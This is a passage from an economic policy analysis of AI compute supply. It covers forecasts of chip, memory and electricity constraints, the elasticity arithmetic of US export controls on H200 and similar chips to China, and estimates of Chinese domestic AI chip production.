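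Dean misjudged logic capacity, writing that wafers were very unlikely to limit chip production over the next three years. The forecast estimated that AI would need at most about 40 percent of the combined capacity of the 3- and 5-nanometre processes by 2027. It didn't account for nearly every new AI chip needing the 3-nanometre process at the same time.

The biggest error was in energy efficiency. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half what Europe 2031 estimates for about the same date. Dean's compute forecast was nearly right, so the chips and their data centres must have used much more power per unit of compute than Dean assumed.

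Spending also exceeded the forecast. Dean expected $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026, but in March Patel put investment across the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion. Compute is growing only slightly faster than Dean forecast, with the recent trend giving 28.5 million H100 equivalents for 2026 instead of 25 million. Inelastic supply would make spending exceed the forecast by more than compute, although Patel's total also includes deposits and construction for later years.

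### Chips, electricity or buildings

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit AI training first, followed by chips. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete in the United States, new power plants wait around five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI still held this view in April 2025, when PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported the group's estimate that the largest AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. In January 2026, Elon Musk called power the ultimate bottleneck, according to Fudan University's *An Assessment of Power Supply Constraints on Europe's Artificial Intelligence Industrial Vision* (2026). Musk has an interest in this argument because he is promoting solar-powered data centres in space.

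Patel and other analysts at SemiAnalysis think chips will be a tighter limit than electricity. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment and says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. Developers are already using ship engines and fuel cells for power. The US grid keeps about 20 percent of its capacity for a few hours of peak demand a year. With enough batteries or backup plants to cover those hours, it could supply up to 200 gigawatts more to data centres, though regulation makes this difficult.

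Costs provide the strongest support for Patel's view. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and doubling the price of its power would raise this only to about $1.50. AI companies can therefore pay far more for electricity, which brings expensive generators into use. But a higher price does little to speed up production of EUV machines.

The rental market also suggests that chips are scarcer than electricity. If electricity were the tighter limit, data-centre owners would have good reason to replace old H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt. Instead, AI companies have signed two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, according to Patel.

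Data centres are quicker to build than chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a typical large one, and xAI completed its Colossus site in 122 days. But Patel acknowledges that construction delays have kept several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised. Labour is another problem. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed around 5,000 people, so building 100 gigawatts at once in the same way would take more than 400,000, in a country with about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects companies to need fewer workers on site as they ship in larger preassembled sections.

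Whether chips or electricity limits AI compute more depends on how many chips the factories make. In 2027, chip supply will probably limit total compute worldwide, while power and construction delay individual sites. If Enverus is right about 2030, that year's chips will need about 50 gigawatts, which the power industry seems able to supply with the orders Patel describes. At Patel's upper limit, they would need about 250 gigawatts, and electricity could easily limit compute more than chip supply does.

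### Delay, slower growth or a ceiling

A supply limit can postpone growth, slow it or cap the amount added each year. The table shows illustrative examples that all start from 45 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Effect of the limit | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None: the stock grows 2.5 times a year | 281 million | 1,758 million |
| No growth in 2027, then 2.5 times a year | 113 million | 703 million |
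| Growth of 1.5 times a year | 101 million | 228 million |
| Additions of 50 million a year | 145 million | 245 million |

A one-year delay and slower growth give almost the same result at the end of 2028, but by the end of 2030 they differ by a factor of three. A forecaster who chooses the wrong explanation for a weak 2027 could therefore be badly wrong about 2030.

A delay is most likely when the missing input is already on its way, as with a factory that opens late. Dean expected slower growth after 2027, with wafer supply limiting growth in chip output to about 25 percent a year. Patel's EUV limit acts as a ceiling on gigawatts, so if chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, the compute added under that ceiling still grows by 40 percent a year.

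Delays can also lengthen as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the results. A small developer can rent chips almost immediately, while a very large one may have to wait four or five years for a new factory. Investors want to see returns before paying for the next step, so longer delays make each step start later. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

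The data don't yet show that slowdown. The compute added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### AI that helps make chips

AI could relax some of these limits by speeding up chip design and production. Dean expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027. But this raised the forecast for that year's average chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's performance for its size, a 9 percent improvement. Dean thought the usual gains were getting harder to achieve and that companies would use most of their automated research for other things.

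AI could immediately raise factory output by improving packaging yields, since failed packages waste scarce memory. In the worked example for 2026, better logic yields alone would not raise output.

A lack of experts limits chip production, though AI might ease this. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that chip factories will provide more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. That limit is very loose. An H100 at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 16-bit operations a year, so reaching the limit would take around 30 trillion H100s running for a year. Shortages of particular specialists matter much sooner. For example, Patel thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than 1,000 people working on EUV optics.

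Trials also take time, because a wafer spends months in production. Engineers who need the result of one trial before starting the next can run only a few a year, however fast AI analyses the results. Running more trials in parallel uses wafers that could have become chips. Musk wants to build a factory that makes a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts that he could develop the manufacturing process quickly.

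AI and robots might also speed up construction, although Epoch AI calls this very speculative. Even a large improvement would take years to affect chip supply. If AI halved the usual four years from groundbreaking to full output, a factory started in January 2028 would reach full output in 2030 instead of 2032.

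## Export controls on finished chips

Forecasts of the world's AI compute do not show which countries will own it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The elasticity of supply largely determines whether a chip that these controls keep out of China goes to another buyer or never gets made.

### Sold elsewhere or never made

Suppose factories make 100 chips a week, China buys 20 of them, and a new control stops it from buying one of those 20. Demand has shrunk, so the price falls. Other buyers then buy a little more and chipmakers make a little less, until the two changes add up to one chip a week.

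Let *s* be the other buyers' share of the market (0.8 here), *D* their elasticity of demand and *E* the elasticity of supply. For each 1 percent fall in the price, the other buyers take *D* × *s* more chips out of every 100, and factories make *E* fewer. The split is therefore:

share that goes to other buyers = *D* × *s*/(*E* + *D* × *s*)

If *D* is 1 and *E* is 0.1, the price falls by 1.1 percent, other buyers take 0.89 of the chip, and the remaining 0.11 is never made. If *E* is 2, the price falls by less than 0.4 percent, and 0.71 of the chip is never made. The table shows the share that goes to other buyers for more illustrative combinations of *D* and *E*. The second row uses the whole-chip elasticity from the earlier example.

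| Supply elasticity | *D* = 0.5 | *D* = 1 | *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 0.27 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 62% | 76% |
| 1 | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 2 | 17% | 29% | 44% |

China loses the same number of chips in every case, and the elasticity determines only how much of that loss becomes a gain for other buyers. The formula is exact for small changes and fairly accurate for a complete ban. If China has 20 percent of the market and loses all access, constant elasticities give 90 and 31 percent, compared with 89 and 29 from the formula.

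For the elasticity of supply to matter, the price also has to be free to move. When customers are already queuing at the current price, Nvidia can sell a chip blocked from export to the next customer without a discount, so every blocked chip goes to another buyer.

Some of those buyers are outside the United States, which IFP estimates has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute. If American data centres took three quarters of the chips those buyers get, they would receive 67 of every 100 at a supply elasticity of 0.1, and the rest of the world would receive 22.

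The formula assumes that Chinese buyers don't turn to other chips, so it overstates the capacity a control frees when they switch to permitted ones, which also need wafers and memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

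### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that licenses American exports, began to review applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new rule covers chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Buyers have to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. The chips also face a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

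Two other conditions concern supply. The first is a volume cap. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of the total shipped so far for use in the United States, measured in processing power. IFP starts from about 2.1 million H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and assumes that three quarters went to the United States, which would cap H200 exports at 787,500. Adding AMD's chips and allowing for undercounted sales, IFP puts the overall limit at 817,000 to one million chips. Exports at that limit would give Chinese companies about four times as much compute as China's own factories could supply in 2026.

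The cap would allow the same exports whether chips were scarce or plentiful. It is also unlikely to grow much, because American customers now mostly buy newer chips.

Under the second condition, the exporter has to certify that its sales to China won't delay any US order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for use in the United States. The legal definition of an advanced chip includes processors made at 16 nanometres or below, so the condition covers chips for phones, PCs and games consoles as well as AI. But it protects only chips for American end use, which leaves out many that US companies install abroad.

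Read strictly, the certification requires the share in the formula to be zero. That is possible only if supply is perfectly elastic or American customers don't want any more chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says it is hard to see how any company could credibly make such a promise. Exporters also can't see what TSMC or the memory makers would do with the freed capacity, so IFP recommends that BIS ask those suppliers directly.

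### Licences, shipments and new bills

Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to allow them in. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a restart later that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the US government had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The number licensed was already within IFP's range for the legal limit.

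The first H200 deliveries arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These sales were 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. At the reported price of $27,000 each, they equal about 89,000 H200s, or a tenth of the number licensed.

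China's government, which wants companies to use domestic chips, held back more H200s in 2026 than the American rule did. CNA reported that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. At $27,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth $16 billion, so most of it can't have been part of that quarter's sales. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 2 percent of the compute in the earlier estimate for 2026.

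Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they got. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost over 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also interim chief executive, told CNBC that the company no longer shipped H200s to anyone, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*.

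A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on renting chips abroad. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), chipmakers now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre can also need a licence if it starts serving a Chinese company with chips it already has.

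Congress may tighten the controls further through two bills. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking them. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. The Chip Security Act, which the same committee passed unanimously in March, is meant to counter smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

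Supporters want to add both measures to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included them, but on 23 November Kasanmascheff described the ban on advanced chips as still a proposed amendment. The version the House passed contained nothing comparable. In early December, lawmakers were still pushing to get the measures into the final bill.

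### When exports take chips from American customers

IFP's March 2026 study offers a method for judging whether selling an H200 to China leaves American customers with one fewer chip. The method treats existing chips separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

For an existing chip, the test is whether any US customer would buy it at the price offered to China. The evidence is mixed. Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 but 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and it ended 2025 with about 700,000 H200s in stock. At the same time, it had a backlog of 3.6 million newer Blackwell chips, which suggests that customers wanted the new chips and not the old ones.

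The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so the chips were still useful. Some American buyers might also have wanted H200s at the $27,000 price for Chinese customers. Online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, although some large buyers could reportedly get them for $17,000 to $19,000. IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock would take chips from American customers.

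The formula gives a similar answer if Nvidia keeps its price fixed and has no queue for the chip. Supply is then in effect perfectly elastic, because Nvidia can fill a Chinese order from unsold stock without selling fewer H200s to anyone else, and without that order the chip would stay unsold. The argument from unsold stock would fail if Nvidia cut the price until all the stock sold, because supply would then be fixed and every chip kept out of China would go to another buyer.

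For new production, IFP sets three conditions. An export takes capacity from American customers if:

- the Chinese and American chips need at least one of the same inputs
- at least one of those shared inputs is scarce
- the inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers

The H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's B200, and much of the equipment that makes its processor can also make newer processors. SK Hynix and Micron use the same process to make memory dies for the H200 and Nvidia's Rubin, so the two chips compete for DRAM wafers even though their finished stacks are different.

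IFP supports the second condition with suppliers' statements that wafers, memory and packaging were all sold out. CNAS adds that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines went from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to 100 percent or more by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. This increase in supply was small and is hard to sustain. TSMC's fourth Arizona factory was fully booked before construction started. The evidence is weakest for packaging, because the American company Amkor reportedly packages most of China's H200s, which relieves TSMC of some of that work.

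The third condition is the hardest to prove, since it depends on what suppliers would have done without the Chinese orders. The best evidence is from March, when Nvidia responded to stalled Chinese sales by moving TSMC capacity from H200s to Rubins, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. If supply were elastic and American demand already satisfied, TSMC might have left that capacity idle.

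American AI companies wouldn't necessarily bear the whole loss. If Nvidia makes H200s with capacity it has already reserved, its Blackwell and Rubin customers have to wait. A company such as xAI, which relies almost entirely on Nvidia, is then more exposed than one that also uses other chips. If Nvidia instead obtains extra capacity from TSMC, the loss could fall on Google, Amazon, AMD or Apple. If it falls on Apple, the United States loses phone processors but no AI compute.

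CNAS concludes more simply that in a shortage, each chip sent to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. This follows from the formula if supply elasticity is zero, and it treats old and new chips as equal. CNAS still favours exporting chips to allies, because most of those exports go to data centres that American companies are building abroad. If those companies could build only at home, they might run short of electricity before chips.

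It also recommends that Congress spend more on computing time for researchers. This received $30 million in 2026, about one dollar for every $23,000 that the big technology companies invest. When chip supply is inelastic, this subsidy mostly moves chips from companies to universities without adding to the total number of chips.

### Six memory stacks against eight

IFP also calculates how many better chips H200 production displaces. An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight of the same kind, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s.

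Those B200s would provide more computing power than the H200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 4,500 by 0.75 gives 3,375, which is 1.7 times what China gets from one H200. By the same method, the loss is nearly twice China's gain for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times for Microsoft's Maia 200.

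These are maximum losses, because IFP assumes that memory supply is completely inelastic. If Chinese orders lead memory makers to produce any more stacks, American customers lose fewer chips. The reallocation formula gives the reduction, because adding an order has an equal and opposite effect to removing one. The illustration below assumes that the other buyers' demand elasticity is 1 and rounds their market share to 100 percent, since 100,000 H200s need only about 0.4 percent of the year's HBM.

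| Elasticity of memory supply | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | Compute lost for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (IFP's assumption) | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 62,500 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 37,500 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.57 |

IFP's claim that the United States loses more compute than China gains holds only if supply elasticity is below about 0.7, assuming the other buyers' demand elasticity is 1. If their demand elasticity is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.35. With memory makers sold out, supply elasticity over a few months is probably well below either threshold, but nobody has measured it.

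The ratio of the loss to China's gain also depends on which input is scarce. An H200 has one large logic die, and a B200 has two of about the same size. If wafers were the limit instead of memory, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, and the loss would be only 1.1 times China's gain.

The loss could be larger with newer chips than IFP's figure for the B200. An H200 has half as much memory as a Rubin, and each gigabyte of the Rubin's HBM4 takes about a third more wafer capacity. The DRAM wafers for 100,000 H200s could therefore supply roughly 37,500 Rubins. If a Rubin provides as much compute as six H100s, as Dean projected, those Rubins would provide 2.25 times as much compute as the H200s.

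By IFP's arithmetic, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 1.5 percent of the compute in the earlier estimate for 2026. Many of those H200s may be among the chips stuck in Hong Kong, in which case American customers lost compute that China hasn't gained.

### Lost sales and research

Opponents of strict controls argue that American chip companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. *Decoupling Risks*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimates how much of that revenue they could lose. China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, including $77 billion (50.7 percent) from American companies. In the report's most extreme scenario, American companies lose all $77 billion to competitors, including $21 billion to South Korean companies and $9 billion to Chinese ones.

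ITIF then assumes that research spending shrinks in proportion to revenue. American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, so the lost sales would cut their $56 billion annual research spending by about $14 billion. ITIF uses the same method to estimate that the industry would lose over 80,000 jobs. If the companies lost only a quarter of their Chinese sales, revenue would fall by $19 billion and research spending by about $3 billion.

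ITIF's full decoupling scenario is hypothetical and covers every kind of chip, from memory to car sensors, while actual US controls are much narrower. The model also leaves out sales to other customers that could replace lost Chinese orders.

Whether this exaggerates the loss depends on the state of the market, because the reallocation formula counts chips, not dollars. If the price has to fall before other buyers will take the extra chips, and their demand elasticity is 1, they get more chips for the same total spending. Sellers then lose all their Chinese revenue even if other buyers take 89 percent of the chips, and ITIF's $77 billion is about right. But if customers are queuing at the current price, sellers can replace every lost order and lose no revenue.

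In late 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the new controls shouldn't hurt the company's results because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12 percent from the previous one, excluding any licensed sales to China. But the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule on overseas data centres could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue over the next year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported. Kress's argument holds as long as the backlog is larger than the lost orders. After that, Jefferies' estimate becomes more plausible.

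The argument that lost sales reduce research is weak for Nvidia in any case. At ITIF's ratio, losing $2.4 billion in quarterly sales would reduce research by about $425 million. But Nvidia's operating expenses that quarter were only $9.2 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could easily pay for more research. The argument is stronger for less profitable companies, and for the many kinds of chips that aren't in short supply.

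### Elasticity over several years

Sales to China could also help American customers by paying for new factories. Supply is more elastic over several years, so a larger share of the chips sold to China would be ones that nobody would otherwise have made. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, a lasting ban on sales to a buyer with a fifth of the market would reduce the industry's output by about 14 percent. Manufacturers would also gain less experience. At the learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM, 14 percent less cumulative output would leave costs about 5 percent higher for the remaining buyers.

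Chinese demand may be large enough to matter. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion at $27,000 each. But chipmakers invest only if they expect demand to last, and either the US or the Chinese government can stop these sales at any time. After the stops and starts of 2026, a memory maker would be unwise to build a factory for these orders. The low short-run elasticity may therefore be the right one to use for demand under temporary licences, even in forecasts several years ahead.

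Nvidia's commitments to suppliers also suggest that Chinese revenue has little effect on new capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that these obligations grew by $111 billion in the quarter to October, 46 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China. If the memory contracts behind most of that increase lead to more factories, an H200 sold to China in 2029 will take much less compute away from American customers than one sold in 2026.

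## Controls on tools and memory, subsidies, and supply inside China

A ban on selling finished chips to China takes effect with the next shipment. A ban on the machines that make chips works much more slowly, because China's existing factories keep running and only new ones lack the machines. A ban on HBM falls in between, since Chinese companies can keep making AI chips until they use up their stocks.

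Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, show how long a tool ban takes. Chinese chipmakers have at least 340 of them, by an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In 2024 and 2025 China imported about 90 a year of the most capable kind, known as immersion machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Suppose all 340 are immersion machines and imports stop. After a year, China would have 21 percent fewer machines than if it had kept buying at that rate. The gap would grow to 44 percent after three years and 57 percent after five. (This illustration ignores breakdowns and improvements in how many wafers each machine can process.)

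Tool bans also make chip bans more effective, because they lower the elasticity of China's own supply. Suppose a chip ban triples the price of AI chips in China. With a domestic supply elasticity of 1, Chinese factories would eventually make three times as many chips, but with an elasticity of 0.2 they would make only 25 percent more.

### Tool and memory controls since 2019

In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, to the country's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more and become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Nobody can test that claim, but SMIC still has to print its finest patterns in several passes on DUV machines.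 Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 percent of the resulting chips work, against the usual 80 percent.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools and advanced chips to China, and applied the rules to some foreign products made with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan added tool controls in 2023, and the Dutch controls covered ASML's most advanced DUV machines. The United States tightened its rules late that year, and in December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

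Chinese companies stocked up when they had warning of export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American tool controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to order years' worth of equipment. The HBM controls took effect only a month after they were announced, but Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month. China ended up with about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

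The MATCH Act, a US bill, would close some of these gaps by making allies match American controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to do so. In December, when Congress was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, Hindustan Times reported a period of eight months. The bill would stop China from buying most of the DUV machines it can still get, and stop ASML from servicing the ones China already has. A service ban would have an effect sooner than a sales ban, because installed machines need spare parts. Critics told IO+ that Chinese companies might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them.

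The bill would also affect buyers outside China. Chinese factories use DUV machines to make ordinary memory and about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips. Phone and PC makers are counting on new Chinese memory to bring prices down, and without it they would compete harder with AI companies for DRAM made elsewhere.

### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the company would make only 200,000. Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Lutnick may have counted only chips made entirely in China, while the higher estimates include processors that TSMC made for Huawei's shell company. The two higher estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI relies partly on figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work.

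Epoch AI adds up the memory Huawei can get from each source and arrives at a median estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures have the weakest support, since Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Together the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The share reaches 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

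Half of these chips exist because Huawei found a substitute for HBM. The 950PR's memory is much slower, at 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 for the 950DT, so Huawei sells the chip mainly for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does. Earlier forecasts didn't account for this substitute. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's total without the 950PR.

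Other estimates vary widely depending on which input the analyst treats as the limit. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese HBM. They thought Chinese factories could make enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs if memory were plentiful.

China's HBM is scarce because its memory makers have only begun to produce it. The largest, CXMT, has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, but no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 50 percent, it would double its output of working HBM without buying new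 tools, so controls on tools don't fully determine China's supply.

The supply of processors is harder to judge. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put China's advanced capacity at under 20,000 wafers a month in February, with a target of 100,000 within two years. Patel and colleagues had estimated 45,000 for SMIC alone by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026, but that range includes processes as old as 22 nanometres.

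Even the lowest figure seems to be enough for Huawei. A 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and roughly 143 dies fit on a wafer. If 40 percent of the dies and 80 percent of the finished packages work, each wafer yields about 23 chips. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would then need about 3,900 wafers a month, a fifth of the 20,000.

Huawei isn't SMIC's only customer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the supply of SMIC's wafers as a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. One of those chipmakers, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from 142,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was using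 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter and raising prices. Memory is probably the tighter limit for Huawei's best chips, while smaller designers may run out of wafers first.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but its computing power per gigabyte would be 9 times Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. ChinaTalk warns that China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing DUV machines at the recent rate.

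### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics say the controls push China to replace foreign technology sooner. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to figures from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, which makes it easier for others to switch. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies to get around its lack of EUV machines. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the dies, but Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked AI chip from Huawei until 2030.

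SMIC has gained too, with record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites observers who say the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

China also began this effort before the recent controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed for domestic chips to supply 70 percent of the Chinese market by 2025, and a state fund put about $20 billion into the industry before starting a second phase in 2019. Some of the growth since then would have happened without the controls.

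Controls on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, while controls on tools and memory make it harder to serve them. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase output. When manufacturers are this short of inputs, extra demand mostly raises prices. Over several years the higher profits can pay for new factories, but only if the manufacturers can get tools.

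Funke and Wende find a similar split in a model of trade between the United States, China and the rest of the world. If the United States stops exporting 80 percent of its advanced chip types to China, Chinese GDP falls by just over 0.6 percent in the following year, or by almost 1.1 percent if other countries join in. American chipmakers lose revenue, while revenue rises for Chinese makers of less advanced chips. The result supports the critics' case about older chips but offers little evidence about AI processors.

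### What happened to trade

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how trade responded to four rounds of American controls from June 2020 to November 2023. It uses data on monthly exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

Their triple-difference method compares exports of the restricted products to China before and after each control. It adjusts for changes in exports of the same products to other countries and in China's purchases of unrestricted products, so that a worldwide boom in tool sales or a general slowdown in China isn't counted as an effect of the controls.

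| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6% |
| Tools from the United States | No clear change |
| Tools from the other economies together | +66% |
| Tools from the EU | +139% |
| Tools from Singapore | +94% |
| Tools from Japan | +65% |
| Tools from Taiwan | −38% |

The 66 percent increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues attribute it to Chinese companies switching to non-American suppliers and buying early because they expected more controls. Korean chipmakers also switched suppliers and bought early in response to Japan's export permits in 2019.

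The estimate for tools may be too high, because a Chinese factory-building boom would also raise demand for the tools that Washington restricted, and the method can't fully separate that from the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in demand for broader product groups, the estimated increase falls from 66 to about 37 percent. The estimate for American chips is only weakly significant. It also averages AI processors with many chips that the controls don't cover, so it understates the effect on restricted chips.

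Early buying could also mean lower sales later. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, and China provided 19 percent of ASML's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Booming demand elsewhere explains part of the drop in China's share. The study's data end before the December 2024 HBM controls, so they can't show whether the later rules worked better.

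### Subsidies and tariffs

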